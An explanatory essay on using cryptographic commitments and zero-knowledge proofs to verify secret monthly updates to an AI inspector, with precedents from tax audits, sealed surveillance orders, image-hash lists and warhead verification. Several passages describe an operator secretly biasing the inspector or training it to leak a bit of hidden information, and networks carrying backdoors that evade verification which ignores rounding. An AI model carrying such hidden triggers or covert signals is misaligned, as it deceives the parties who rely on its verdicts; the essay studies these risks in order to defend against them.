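# Zero-knowledge proofs about secret updates to an AI inspector

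## Why keep an inspector's update secret, and what could a zero-knowledge proof add?

An AI inspector is an AI model that reads the records of a company, state or other body and returns a verdict on whether it broke an agreed rule. Whoever trains the inspector may want to hide its inner workings, because a body that knows them can learn to pass inspection while breaking the rules. But this secrecy also prevents the inspected bodies from examining the model that judges them. A zero-knowledge proof is a cryptographic method for showing that a statement about a secret is true while revealing nothing else about the secret. It might let the inspector's owner keep the model hidden and still show that it meets requirements everyone agreed on beforehand.

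The idea of an AI inspector comes largely from work on agreements between rivals. *AI Tools for Existential Security* (Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt, 2025) suggests that AI systems could serve as arms inspectors, because the parties might trust such a system not to leak what it reads. *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (AI Frontiers, 2026) proposes giving American and Chinese inspectors read-only access to AI companies' messages, work logs, code and records of computer use. These human inspectors might use AI models to search the material for possible violations, then review the results. *Computational Compliance for AI Regulation* (2026) describes an automated "Inspector" that judges whether an AI system complies with laws such as the EU AI Act. It requires the Inspector's input to cover everything relevant to compliance and reflect the system's current state.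 This requirement matters because no proof about an inspector can make up for an incomplete record.

### Twelve companies and a monthly update

The operator trains and runs the inspector and produces the proofs. An inspected party is a company, state or other body that the inspector judges, and it checks the proofs. An update is a retrained version of the inspector. The operator does not disclose the update's weights, which are the numbers set in training that determine how the model behaves. The specification is the list of requirements that the operator and inspected parties agree every update must meet.

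Suppose, then, that twelve companies have agreed on some rules and on an operator. The inspector reads records of 512 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one, so a record is about a page of text) and answers "violation" or "none". The operator retrains it every month. The specification has seven clauses:

- (A) The inspector outputs only those two verdicts.
- (B) It falsely accuses on at most 0.1% of the lawful records in an agreed pool. A false accusation is a verdict of "violation" on a record that breaks no agreed rule.
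- (C) It agrees with the previous version on a list of decided cases.
- (D) Its verdict does not depend on the party's name.
- (E) Small irrelevant changes to a record do not flip the verdict.
- (F) The operator trained it by an agreed method on agreed data.
- (G) It reports nothing but violations of the agreed rules.

Some of these clauses guard against an inspector that simply works badly. Clause B allows at most ten false accusations in a pool of 10,000 lawful records. Clause C prevents conduct the inspector cleared in March from becoming a violation in April because of a retraining nobody outside could see. Clauses D and G are aimed more at an operator who uses the inspector to target somebody, by making it stricter with one company than with its rivals or by training it to answer "violation" when a record mentions, say, an unreleased product. Under clause E, a change in a company's date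 format should neither trigger an accusation nor hide a violation.

### What the companies could do with the weights

Strategic classification is a branch of machine-learning theory about classifiers whose subjects adapt to them. The standard example is a bank that decides who gets a loan. *Strategic Classification in the Dark* (Ghalme, Nair and colleagues, 2021) mentions applicants who hold several credit cards because the bank's rule rewards it, although this has nothing to do with whether they will repay. Similarly, a company that learned which phrases in a work log lead the AI inspector to answer "violation" could rewrite its logs without changing its behavior.

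Publishing an inspector is more dangerous if it is a neural network than if it is a simple scoring rule. Zhong, Merbaum and colleagues (2026) point out in *Certified but Private* that disclosing a network's parameters enables white-box attacks, in which the attacker uses the parameters to work out an input that fools the model. They add that the parameters can leak information about the training data. If the operator trained the inspector on the twelve companies' records, publishing it might reveal something about each company's business to the other eleven.

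Outsiders can learn a good deal about a hidden classifier from its decisions, so keeping the weights secret does not keep the inspector's behaviour secret for long. Ghalme and colleagues give the example of SCHUFA, the German credit-scoring algorithm. A data-donation platform collected samples from the public to reverse-engineer it. Twelve companies that pool a month's verdicts could do something similar. This is one reason to retrain the inspector monthly, since a new version makes part of what they learned out of date.

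Several theoretical results, however, count against secrecy. Ghalme and colleagues define the "price of opacity" as a rule's error rate when parties respond to their guess at the rule, minus its error rate when they respond to the rule itself. This price can be large even when the guess is good. A firm that expects gaming sets its bar higher, so even a qualified applicant has to make some effort to pass, and one who misjudges the bar stops short of it or gives up. Since people who adapt tend to end up close to the bar, a small error in the guess can change the outcome for many of them. Secrecy then harms people whom the firm would have accepted had it published the rule, some of them fully qualified. The effect appeared in experiments on synthetic data and on a large set of loan requests, though the price can also be negative, in which case secrecy helps.

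*Should Decision-Makers Reveal Classifiers in Online Strategic Classification?* (Shao, Xie and Yang, 2025) studies a setting closer to monthly updates. The parties being classified know the earlier classifiers but not the current one. They respond to a weighted average of the earlier ones, in which each step back in time multiplies the weight by a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. Compared with full disclosure, the decision-maker's worst-case number of mistakes goes up by a factor of 1/(1 − γ) or k, depending on the regime, where k is the largest number of different starting points that parties can alter to look like the same case. When γ is 0.9, which represents a long memory, the first factor is 10. Part of the reason for the increase is that a party who is guessing may change its features even when it cannot pass, and the decision-maker then cannot tell which of up to k starting points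 it came from. Under full disclosure, that party would know it could not pass and have no reason to change anything, so the decision-maker would see its original features.

It is unclear how far these results apply to the inspector. Shao and colleagues prove their bounds for the worst case and for deterministic learning algorithms, and they assume that some rule makes no mistakes once parties respond to it, which is a demanding assumption for a neural network that reads work logs. In the other model, the bank can calculate how applicants will respond to a published rule and prepare for it, but an operator who publishes a network's weights may face white-box attacks it did not foresee. Keeping the weights secret therefore still looks reasonable. But the results undermine the assumption that hiding everything is the safe default, and honest companies are among those harmed when that assumption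 is wrong.

An operator can also publish some information about the inspector and keep the rest secret. *Bayesian Strategic Classification* (2024) models parties who share a probability distribution over which classifier is in use, and a learner who may release partial information about it. Partial release can raise accuracy, because it can help qualified parties pass without telling unqualified ones enough to do the same. A public specification with secret weights is an example. The paper assumes that the released information is true, but the twelve companies have only the operator's word that this month's update meets clauses A to G.

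### When nobody can check

A real example is SyRI (*Systeem Risico Indicatie*), a Dutch government system that linked files from public bodies and flagged people for investigation for benefit and tax fraud. The State kept the risk model and its indicators secret, arguing that citizens could otherwise adjust their conduct. In court, the State said that SyRI was a simple decision tree with no self-learning, and that its inspectorate had validated the risk models. The Hague District Court (2020) could verify neither claim. It also saw a risk that the system would make links based on bias, for instance against people of lower socio-economic status or with an immigration background, and it could not tell whether the State had neutralised that risk. It also could not see how people could defend themselves against a risk report. The court held that the legislation violated the right to private life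 under the European Convention on Human Rights.

The court said expressly that its ruling did not oblige the State to publish the model. It objected that there was no insight into the model and no "further legal safeguards to compensate for this lack of insight". That leaves room, at least in principle, for a secret model with compensating safeguards. The question of whether a cryptographic proof could be one of them did not arise. A proof alone would not have answered all the court's objections to SyRI, because the judges also objected to the amount of personal data involved and the lack of an independent review before each project.

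The obvious alternative is an auditor. In *Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models*, Waiwitlikhit, Stoica and colleagues (2024) doubt that this often works, because the auditor needs access to the secrets, rare expertise and strong security, and in many cases the two sides have no candidate they both trust. They also consider two other options. The owner can release the data, the random seed and the final weights so that anyone can replay the training, but this ends the secrecy. Or the parties can use multi-party computation, which lets them run the computation jointly while keeping their inputs hidden from one another. By the paper's rough estimate, the versions that withstand cheating need up to 5 petabytes of communication to train a network of only eight layers, or $450,000 in cloud network charges.

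The paper's case against auditors seems a little hasty for the running example. Twelve companies in one country might well find a firm they all accept, and hiring it might be cheaper than cryptography. Agreeing on an auditor is harder when the inspected parties are rival states. The monthly schedule adds to the difficulty, because each month the auditor receives a new set of secret weights, which creates another chance of a leak.

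### Commitments and zero-knowledge proofs

The cryptographic route starts with a commitment, a short published value that fixes a secret without revealing it. The operator can make one by computing a hash, a short fingerprint of a file, from the update's weights and a random number. Governance proposals already use commitments in the opposite direction, where the AI developer keeps the secret. One of the sample rules in *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research non-profit, would require AI developers to give an independent body a commitment to every saved version of their models.

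A commitment is hiding, meaning that the published value reveals nothing about the weights, so the operator can post it without helping anyone game the inspector. It is also binding, meaning that the operator cannot find other weights that fit the same value. The companies therefore know that anything the operator later proves about "the model behind this commitment" concerns one fixed model.

A zero-knowledge proof involves a public statement and a secret witness. The statement is the claim the companies want established, for example "the weights behind this month's commitment give 'none' on this record". The witness is the private information that makes the claim true, here the weights, the random number in the commitment and the intermediate values of the computation. Peng, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Machine Learning*, write the core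 of such a statement as an equation:

F(x, y, θ) = f_θ(x) − y = 0

Here x is the record and y the verdict, both public, while θ stands for the weights and stays in the witness. The operator runs a proving program on statement and witness and gets a proof, a piece of data. Each company runs a checking program on the statement and the proof alone, and the program accepts or rejects. Checking is usually much cheaper than proving, which suits an arrangement with one operator and twelve checkers. (How a neural network becomes an equation that such programs can handle is a subject of its own.)

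Three guarantees make the proof worth having, and Zhong and colleagues define them in roughly this way:

- Completeness: if the witness really does make the statement true, the checking program accepts the proof. An operator whose update meets a clause can therefore not fail the check by bad luck.
- Soundness: a prover with realistic computing power can get a false statement accepted only with negligible probability. For the companies this is the point of the whole exercise, since an operator whose update breaks a proved clause has no practical way to produce a passing proof.
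- Zero knowledge: the proof reveals nothing about the witness beyond the fact that a valid one exists. The operator can hand the same proof to all twelve companies, and they learn that the statement is true and nothing more about the weights.

All three concern the statement exactly as written. If clause B refers to a pool of unusually easy records, a sound proof shows only that the inspector does well on easy records.

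### One verdict, the model, or how it was made

Peng and colleagues divide research on zero-knowledge proofs for machine learning (zkML) into verifiable inference, verifiable testing and verifiable training. The same division works for the inspector if we define testing a little more broadly.

A proof of inference shows that the committed model gave a stated verdict on a stated input. A company that receives a "violation" verdict can use the proof to confirm that the operator did not make it up.

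Most of the specification is about the model itself. Clauses B and C are claims about its verdicts on a whole list of records, which is what Peng and colleagues mean by testing. Clauses D and E compare verdicts across different versions of a record, and a fixed list may not be enough to check them. The system of Zhong and colleagues goes beyond a fixed list by proving that a network gives the same label to every input within a set distance of a given one. Clauses A and G are also about the model, although G is much harder to define precisely.

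Clause F is about how the operator made the model. It requires a proof of training, which shows that the committed weights came from running a stated training procedure on committed data.

A proof of one of these is easily mistaken for a proof of another. An operator who has made the inspector harsher towards one company can still prove that the model produced every harsh verdict. A model trained exactly as agreed may still break clause B, since following a procedure doesn't guarantee any particular error rate. Waiwitlikhit and colleagues also acknowledge that their proof of training doesn't protect against someone tampering with the data beforehand. Conversely, an update could pass clause B comfortably even if the operator had trained it on files the companies never agreed to hand over.

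The commitment ties the proofs together. In the protocol of Waiwitlikhit and colleagues, the model's owner commits to the data and the weights and proves that training on the data produced the weights. A user can then send any audit function of data and weights, and the owner returns the result with a second proof. The owner has to hash the weights again inside that second proof, so that the user can match them to the commitment from training. Without that step, an operator could prove clause F about one model and clause B about another.

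## Have proofs been used for other secret rules?

Researchers have worked out versions of this idea for tax audits, sealed surveillance orders, secret lists of illegal images and nuclear warheads. In each, someone commits to a secret and then proves things about it. This work consists of proposals, prototypes and a laboratory demonstration, so it is better evidence of what such proofs can establish than of how institutions would adapt to them.

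### The same rule for everyone

A tax authority has much the same reason to hide its rule for choosing whom to audit as the inspector's operator has to hide its method. But if the rule is secret, an audited taxpayer cannot tell whether the rule or an official picked them. *Accountable Algorithms* (Kroll, Huey and colleagues, 2017) proposes a remedy meant to ensure procedural regularity, which means that the authority decides every case under one set of rules, fixed beforehand and applied consistently.

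In their scheme, the authority publishes commitments to its rule, to each taxpayer's data and to each decision. It then gives a zero-knowledge proof, which anyone can check, that the committed rule, applied to the committed data, produces the committed decision. The commitment to the rule is the same in every case, so people can also see that the authority never switched rules. If a taxpayer goes to court, the judge can order the authority to open the commitments and can check that the contents match. Without the proofs, an authority could commit to gibberish and nobody would notice until it had to open the commitments.

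The authority has to commit to the rule well before it sees any tax returns. Otherwise a corrupt authority could choose its victims, guess what their returns will contain and write a rule to catch them.

An inspector's operator could do much the same. If every verdict came with a proof that referred to the same commitment, each company would know that it faced the same model as its rivals that month. But this is less useful for an inspector than for a tax rule. The operator reads the same twelve companies' records every month and can guess next month's records rather well, so committing a few weeks ahead gives limited protection. A single neural network can also treat companies very differently. A judge could see at once whether a one-page audit rule singled out florists, but might not find similar treatment in the inspector's weights even after studying them for a year.

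Kroll and colleagues acknowledge that machine learning poses a difficulty because the designer does not write the rule directly. Policymakers first have to decide which properties the rule should have, and the system can then prove that the rule has them. One of their examples is a proof that a credit score would have been the same if the applicant's gender had been different. The software computes the decision once with each gender and compares the results. Clause D could work the same way with the company's name swapped, at least for the records on which the operator runs the comparison.

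Kim (2017), in *Auditing Algorithms for Discrimination*, replies that technical tools alone cannot prevent discriminatory outcomes, because the causes of bias often lie in broader social processes rather than in the code. This applies to the inspector too. If one company's engineers wrote terse work logs and the inspector found terse logs suspicious, that company would draw more accusations than its rivals, and swapping the companies' names would not reveal the bias.

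A proof about committed data also doesn't show that the data match the world. Kroll and colleagues discuss the US diversity visa lottery, which awards 50,000 green cards a year using a public rule and secret applications. The State Department could prove that it ran the committed software on the committed applications, using a random number that it did not control alone. But it could still add "shills", entries that belong to no real applicant, and give a winning place to anyone it liked. The proof would still be valid, because it covers whatever entries the department committed to.

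### Sealed surveillance orders

Frankle, Park and colleagues (2018) discuss this gap at more length in *Practical Accountability of Secret Processes*. A US law enforcement agency can obtain a suspect's data from a technology company with a federal judge's order. Judges often seal these orders and forbid the company to talk about them, because a suspect who knew about the surveillance would change their behavior. In 2016, Google received 27,850 requests from US agencies. The public cannot see whether the agencies asked only for what the judges had allowed, and abuse is a real risk. Police arrested a Brooklyn prosecutor in 2016 for allegedly forging judges' signatures for about a year to eavesdrop on a love interest.

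The proposed system has a public ledger, a log that people can add to but nobody can edit. When a judge signs an order, the judge posts a commitment to it and the date on which the seal expires. The agency posts a commitment to its request, together with a proof that the request fits the order. The company does the same for the data it hands over. Anyone can check the proofs, and so confirm that the orders, requests and data follow a public rule without seeing their contents.

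One type of proof in the prototype shows that two commitments contain the same thing, for example that the email address in the agency's request is the one in the judge's order. Because this reveals which order authorized the request, another type shows only that the request matches one of up to 1,000 orders. Each proof is 287 bytes. A computer with 16 processor cores took between a few seconds and a couple of minutes to produce a proof, and at most about a third of a second to check one. These figures are a poor guide to how much computation proofs about an inspector would need, because the main work in each proof was hashing one or two messages of at most 1,232 bytes, which takes far less computation than running a neural network.

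Another part of the design might transfer more easily. The prototype's proofs depend on keys that someone must generate beforehand from random numbers, and anyone who knows those numbers can prove false statements. Frankle and colleagues suggest that several reputable institutions, such as the Supreme Court, generate the keys jointly. The keys are then safe if at least one institution behaves honestly and destroys its share of the numbers. If the twelve companies generated the keys together, each would have to trust only itself.

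The courts would also use multi-party computation to publish totals, such as the number of orders against Google, without any judge revealing their own figure. Each judge would split their figure into twelve shares and send one to each of twelve appeal courts, which would compute the total together. In a simulation with 1,000 judges, the appeal courts' part took less than 20 seconds. The companies could similarly find out how many accusations the inspector made in a month without any company telling its rivals how many it had received.

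None of this prevents people from logging falsehoods. If an agency commits to one request and sends the company another, the company can notice and tell the judge. But if the agency and the company collude, they can log nothing or keep a consistent but false record. Frankle and colleagues concede that technology alone cannot ensure the log matches events, and they rely on judges to check the ledger when the data is used as evidence in court.

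The inspector has a similar problem. A company has every reason to complain about an unjustified "violation" but will keep quiet about an undeserved "none". Its eleven rivals are harmed by the undeserved "none" but never see the record. They could require the operator to post a proof for every verdict, including the favorable ones, but an operator and a company working together could still feed the inspector an invented record.

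*Public Accountability vs. Secret Laws* (Goldwasser and Park, 2017) describes a protocol that lets the public verify that secret records comply with laws that are also secret. This would expose an agency that broke its own rules, but people who cannot read a law have little way of knowing whether complying with it is good. The twelve companies are better off in this respect because they know the specification and lack only the weights.

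The surveillance system was a prototype. Stephen Smith, the federal magistrate judge whose proposal inspired it, called it a "proof of concept" in the announcement by MIT's computer science laboratory (MIT CSAIL, 2018). He hoped court administrators would take up the idea once it became reality.

### Who approved the list?

In 2021 Apple proposed a system to detect known images of child sexual abuse in iCloud Photos. *The private set intersection (PSI) protocol of the Apple CSAM detection system* (Decentralized Thoughts, 2021) explains that Apple's server would hold a set of perceptual hashes of such images, and each user's device would hold the perceptual hashes of the user's photos. A perceptual hash is a fingerprint designed to stay the same when someone resizes or slightly edits a picture. The two sides would find the matches between their sets without otherwise revealing them. Apple's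 set had to be secret, so users could not tell whether somebody had added other images to it, such as a political cartoon.

Scheffler, Kulshrestha and Mayer (2023), in *Public Verification for Private Hash Matching*, designed three checks that the service could offer the public:

- a certificate that outside groups approve the list
- a proof that a particular lawful image is not on the list
- a guarantee that users eventually learn of false matches

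Scheffler and colleagues describe the protocols as practical, efficient and compatible with existing matching systems. Their code for the Apple system is public in *public-verification* (2021), a repository of Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy (CITP). They say that technology cannot fully settle whether people should trust the list or the software that uses it. The certificate helps only those who trust the groups that signed it, and the second check covers only images that somebody thought to ask about. Apple never tried the checks on its own system. According to a personal blog post, *A (late) Layman’s Overview of the Technology Behind Apple’s CSAM Detection*, the company postponed the rollout in 2021 and had scrapped the system by September 2023.

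Certification by outside groups would work well for the parts of the specification that are lists, such as the pool of lawful records in clause B and the decided cases in clause C. A trade association, a regulator and the companies themselves could each read the entries, strike out the ones they dispute and sign the rest, even if the list had to stay hidden from everyone else.

This approach would not work for the inspector itself, because a network's behavior is not written down anywhere in it. An outside group can check the entries in an image list and tell fairly directly from them what it will flag, although an innocent photo can share a hash with an illegal one. If the operator had trained the inspector to answer "violation" whenever a record mentions an unreleased product, no particular weight would contain this instruction. Even with full access to the weights, the group would have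 to run the model on records and look at its verdicts.

The check for a lawful image has a counterpart here, a proof that the inspector answers "none" on a given lawful record. This guarantee is weaker because changing a few words of the record might change the network's verdict, whereas if a photo's hash is not on the list, no edited copy with the same hash will match either.

Notification of false matches is easier to apply to the AI inspector. In some arrangements, the inspector would only flag records for human investigators, and a company they cleared might never learn that it had been suspected. If cleared companies were notified, the companies could count false accusations on their real records and compare the rate with the 0.1% that clause B allows on the pool.

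### Two warheads and a game of marbles

In nuclear disarmament, an inspector wants to confirm that the object a country is about to dismantle is a real warhead, but the country wants to keep the warhead's design secret. The usual proposal is to put an "information barrier" between the detector and the inspector, a device that strips out the sensitive data. Physics World's *Nuclear inspection protocol inspired by game of marbles* notes that the inspector might use the device to siphon off data, and the owner might rig it so that harmless objects pass as warheads. Glaser, Barak and Goldston, in *A New Approach to Nuclear Warhead Verification Using a Zero-Knowledge Protocol*, add that such barriers make inspection systems more complex and hard to certify.

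*A Zero-Knowledge Protocol for Nuclear Warhead Verification* (2014) proposes an alternative that never produces the sensitive data, and a marble game illustrates the idea. Alice wants to convince Bob that two cups hold the same number of marbles without telling him the number. If each cup holds 30, she puts 70 marbles into each of two buckets while he isn't looking, to bring each total to 100. Bob decides which cup to empty into which bucket, then counts the marbles in both. He finds 100 in each, as he would for any number the cups shared, so the count doesn't reveal that number.

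Now suppose the cups hold 30 and 20. Alice can prepare buckets of 70 and 80, but she has to guess which cup Bob will empty into which. Half the time she guesses wrong, and he counts 110 and 90. Her chance of guessing right five times in a row is 1 in 32.

In warhead inspections, the host country takes Alice's role. It wants to show that a test item is the same as a reference item. It secretly preloads two arrays of neutron detectors with a "negative" of the reference item's radiograph, the image that neutrons make after passing through it. The inspector chooses at random which array goes with which item. If the items match, the neutrons fill in what the negative left out, and both images come out flat. In slides on the protocol, Glaser and Goldston (2015) put the inspector's confidence at 50% after one round and 95% after five. Their radiographs came from computer simulations. Cosmos' *Fake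 nuclear warheads exposed with neutron imaging* reports that Sébastien Philippe and colleagues later demonstrated the comparison on physical objects, though not on warheads.

The proof shows only that the two items are alike, so a fake will pass if the reference item is an identical fake. Somebody still has to establish that the reference item, or template, is a real warhead. Philippe, Barak and Glaser (2015) call the method template matching.

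The warhead test is in one way a closer precedent for the AI inspector than a tax rule or an image list. The parties compare how two objects respond to neutrons without reading the warhead's design, much as one might compare how two models respond to records. The host also has to load the detectors before it knows the weapons inspector's choice. The companies could gain a similar advantage by choosing test records only after the operator has committed to the update.

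Clause C uses the previous version of the inspector as a kind of template. If the companies had good reasons to accept the March version, its agreement with the April version on decided cases is some reason to accept the new one. But a bias in the March version can pass into the April version without breaking the clause. The operator also cannot ask for a perfect match, as the host does with warheads, because retraining is meant to change the inspector. The new version therefore has to differ from the old one somewhere, and clause C covers only the cases on its list.

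## Which requirements on a neural inspector can be stated precisely enough to prove?

To prove clause C, the operator needs a statement that a computer can check, such as "on each of these 400 records, the April version gives the verdict printed beside it". Most of the other clauses are vaguer. Clause E mentions "small irrelevant changes", and no program can test for those until somebody decides which changes qualify. So the operator and the companies must first translate each clause into mathematics, and the translation can leave out part of what they meant.

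*Verification of Neural Networks* (Bollig, 2026) explains why some requirements may not translate into mathematics at all. An animal classifier is presumably correct if it recognises dogs as dogs and cats as cats, but defining mathematically when a picture shows a dog is extremely hard, and anyone who managed it would probably no longer need the network. Similarly, the companies want a neural inspector because nobody knows how to write an ordinary program that decides whether a page of work logs shows a violation.

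Properties that a good inspector should have are easier to state. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds distinguishes properties, which should always or never be true of a system, from a specification, which describes what the system does. In his terms, clauses A to G are all properties. They restrict the inspector without defining the right verdict on each record, so a bad inspector might satisfy all of them.

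### Six forms of requirement

Let f be the April inspector and θ its weights. For a record x, f(x) = 1 means "violation" and f(x) = 0 means "none". The symbol ∀ means "for every", ∃ means "there exists" and ⇒ means "implies".

| What the requirement is about | General form | Clauses |
|---|---|---|
| Listed records | a condition on f(x₁), …, f(xₙ) | B, C |
| A rate over a distribution | Pr[f(x) = 1] ≤ p, for x drawn at random from D | B, as the companies probably mean it |
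| All records in a region | ∀x: P(x) ⇒ Q(f(x)) | A, D, E |
| Two versions of the model | ∀x in R: f(x) = g(x) | C, if it goes beyond a list |
| The history of the weights | ∃ data S and seed r: θ = Train(S, r) | F |
| Meaning | ∀x: f(x) = 1 ⇒ V(x), where V has no formula | G |

The research literature covers the first four rows fairly well. *Safety and Trust in Artificial Intelligence with Abstract Interpretation* (Singh, Laurel and colleagues, 2025) builds each requirement from a precondition, which selects some inputs, and a postcondition, which specifies what the network must do on them. A single-execution requirement, such as clause A, applies to each output separately. A relational requirement compares several runs of one or more networks, as clause D does with verdicts under different names. If the precondition is a probability distribution, the requirement is probabilistic.

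Clause F doesn't fit this scheme because Singh and colleagues treat a trained network as a function from inputs to outputs, which doesn't record how the network was trained. If two operators got identical weights from different data, f would be the same for both. Clause F therefore has to refer to the training, and it can do so precisely, however hard it may be to prove. It requires that there exist a dataset S and a random seed r such that S matches a published commitment, every file in S is on the agreed list, and the agreed training program turns S and r into θ.

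Clause A, which says that f(x) is 0 or 1 for every x, is the easiest. It holds whatever the weights are if the network computes a score for each verdict and a public last step outputs the verdict with the higher score. The only case left to settle is a tie. Bollig's notation for "the highest-scoring answer" returns a set, which contains both verdicts if their scores are equal, and he then takes the lowest-numbered one. The companies would presumably want a tie to count as "none".

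The function f needs an exact definition too. Verification tools often treat a network's numbers as real numbers, but computers round them. In *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge*, Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues (2025) point out that guarantees for the idealised network do not carry over to the rounded one. Researchers have built networks with backdoors, or hidden triggers, that no analysis can detect if it ignores rounding. So the clauses should refer to the exact program that judges the records, including its rounding.

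### False accusations and decided cases

Clause B is simple to write for a pool of 10,000 lawful records:

f(x₁) + f(x₂) + … + f(x₁₀₀₀₀) ≤ 10

However, a company wants to know that Pr[f(x) = 1] ≤ 0.001 when x comes from the lawful records the inspector will process next month. Nobody can write that distribution down. Cordeiro and colleagues note that the inputs a network receives in operation usually have no precise mathematical definition, and that people approximate them with small regions around the training examples.

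Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *FAIRZK*, similarly object to proving that a model is fair on a particular dataset, because the result may not generalise to other inputs. They instead use aggregate information, such as the difference between two groups' averages for each feature, to derive a bound on unfairness for any inputs that fit those aggregates. A census can supply averages for income or spending, but prose seems to have no equivalent, since the average of the 300th word on a page means nothing. Proofs about the inspector probably have to rely on a pool of records, and how much the pool reveals about other records depends on its size and on how the parties chose it.

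The labels also cause problems. Suppose reviewers missed 20 real violations among the 10,000 records they marked as lawful. An inspector that judged every record correctly would accuse on those 20 and fail clause B, while a less accurate one that missed them would pass. Lawful records that reviewers mistook for violations never enter the pool, so the inspector can accuse on all of them without affecting the count. And if all twelve companies have to agree that a record is lawful, the pool will exclude disputed records, which are probably the ones most likely to draw false accusations.

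Clause B also allows all ten false accusations to fall on the same company. If each company contributed an equal share of the pool, about 833 records, that company would face a false accusation rate of 1.2%, twelve times the limit. The companies could agree on a separate limit for each company, but 0.1% of 833 is less than one record, so they would need a larger pool to allow any false accusations.

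Clause C requires that f(x) = g(x) for every x in L, where g is the March version and L is the list of decided cases. Bollig gives the same formula for replacing a large network with a smaller one that behaves identically on some set of inputs. Because L is finite and the March verdicts are known, the operator can prove that f reproduces them without involving the March model. The proof must involve both models if the companies want agreement on every record of some type. Cordeiro and colleagues point out that VNN-LIB, the standard format for questions to verification tools, cannot express this requirement because it refers to one network at a time.

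Clause C also does not fully match its purpose. If a company wins an appeal against a March verdict, the clause as written requires the April version to repeat the mistake. Listing the final decisions would solve this, at least for verdicts that somebody appealed.

### Ignoring the company's name

The simplest way to satisfy clause D is to delete the name field before the record reaches the network. The deletion is a public step, so it is easy to prove.

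Alternatively, the clause could require that changing only the name never changes the verdict. If x[a] is record x with company a in the name field, this says:

∀x, ∀a, b: f(x[a]) = f(x[b])

A model without a name field automatically satisfies the formula. A model that receives the name but doesn't use it also satisfies the formula, so the formula is a weaker requirement than leaving out the name field, but it is harder to prove. Checking it on the pool alone takes twelve runs per record, or 120,000 in all. The companies would need it only if the inspector had to know the name, for instance because some rule applied to only three of them.

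Neither version guarantees equal treatment, as the example of the terse work logs showed. Email domains, project code names and working hours could also identify a company. Zhang and colleagues note that such correlated attributes can bring a bias back after a developer removes the sensitive one from the training data. If the operator swapped only the name field, the header would name one company while the emails came from another.

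A formula has to compare outcomes to catch such proxies. Zhang and colleagues use two common measures. Statistical parity measures the gap between two groups' rates of favorable decisions, which here are the shares of each company's records that the inspector clears. A small gap would be unfair if one company broke the rules more often. Equal opportunity compares the rates only among those who deserve the favorable decision, which here means lawful records. This is closer to what the companies mean, but it brings back the problem with labels, because somebody has to say which records are lawful.

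Yadav, Roy Chowdhury and colleagues (2024), in *FairProof*, use a definition that needs no labels. It says that similar cases should get the same decision. For a particular case x*, a distance d and a limit ε:

∀x: d(x, x*) ≤ ε ⇒ f(x) = f(x*)

The distance gives sensitive features a weight of 0, so two applicants who differ only in race or gender are at distance zero. With twelve possible company names, the method would set the name to each in turn, find how far the other features can move before the verdict changes, and report the smallest of the twelve distances. Each company could get such a certificate for its own record. But a domain expert has to define the distance. An expert can plausibly say how much a difference in income matters in a loan application, while it is much less clear how far apart two pages of work logs are.

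### Small irrelevant changes

Clause E has the same difficulty. It is usually formalised as local robustness, which has the same form as the formula above except that the distance counts every feature. Bollig's version adds up the absolute differences between the input numbers. This is reasonable for images, because a small total means slightly different shades. In a text, deleting the word "not" can turn a lawful record into a violation, while a new date format can alter dozens of tokens without changing the substance. A distance that counts changed tokens would wrongly treat the new date format as the larger change.

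A network converts tokens into lists of numbers, so one could measure distance between those lists instead. But this leads to what Cordeiro and colleagues call the embedding gap. In their example, an input is either "yes" or "no", encoded as 0.0 and 1.0. To save computation, people usually have the verification tool cover every value in between, although 0.97 means neither. Similarly, most points near a word's numbers correspond to no word. A proof that covered all these points would cover the real words among them. But the proof would fail if the inspector's verdict changed at any of these points, even one that no record could produce.

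A list of harmless edits seems more promising. The parties could agree on a set T of edits, such as changes to date format, spacing, or British versus American spelling, and require that f(t(x)) = f(x) for every edit t in T. The companies can read such a list and argue about it. Proving this requirement is still not trivial, since a record with 20 editable items that each have three forms has about 3.5 billion versions.

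The companies might also want clause E to hold for all records, not only around chosen ones. *Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks* (2026) calls this global robustness and classes it as a hyperproperty, a requirement on several runs together. A definition that forbids any single-word change from altering the verdict would make the inspector useless, because any record can be turned into any other one word at a time, so all records would have to get the same verdict. Cordeiro and colleagues mention a definition that avoids this by allowing the verdict to flip close to the decision boundary. Limiting the requirement to a list of harmless edits, such as new date formats, also avoids it, because no series of those edits turns a lawful record into a violation. Still, Singh and colleagues consider global requirements hard to formulate for language in general, since the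 individual features that a network processes have no clear meaning.

### An inspector that never accuses anyone

Singh and colleagues note that a classifier that gives the same answer to every input is perfectly robust but very inaccurate. An inspector that always answered "none" would satisfy clauses A, B, D and E. It would also satisfy clause G, because it would report nothing. Only clause C would rule it out directly, and only if the list of decided cases included some violations.

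Each company might want such an inspector for itself, but it also wants its rivals to get caught. The specification therefore needs another clause, such as one requiring the inspector to answer "violation" on at least 95% of an agreed pool of known violations. This clause has the same form as clause B and depends on labels in the same way.

An inspector can meet even a specification without such holes for bad reasons. Singh and colleagues describe a method for finding which features a robustness proof relies on. For networks with standard training, the proofs relied on spurious features that didn't match human intuition. An inspector could likewise pass clause E because its verdict depends mostly on which department wrote the log. Changing the date format wouldn't affect the verdict, but the inspector would also be ignoring much of the evidence.

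### What is a violation?

Clause G requires that V(x) be true whenever f(x) = 1, where V(x) means "x shows a violation of an agreed rule". Its logical form is almost as simple as that of clause A. The difficulty is that V is defined only by the text of the rules and the judgement of the people who apply them.

Taken literally, the formula also forbids every false accusation, although clause B allows ten. The companies presumably meant that the operator must not use the verdict to signal something else, such as an unreleased product. Clause A limits the inspector to two possible verdicts, so it can pass on at most one bit of information per record, but one bit is enough to reveal that a record mentions a new product. The companies could add a requirement that inserting such a mention into a lawful record never changes the verdict, though this would cover only the secrets somebody thought to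 test.

Otherwise, the parties have to replace V with something a computer can evaluate. They could use a list of labelled cases, so that V(x) means "the reviewers marked x as a violation". Clause G would then cover only the records on the list, and it would inherit the reviewers' mistakes. An operator who knew the list in advance could also train the inspector to react to a phrase that appears nowhere in it.

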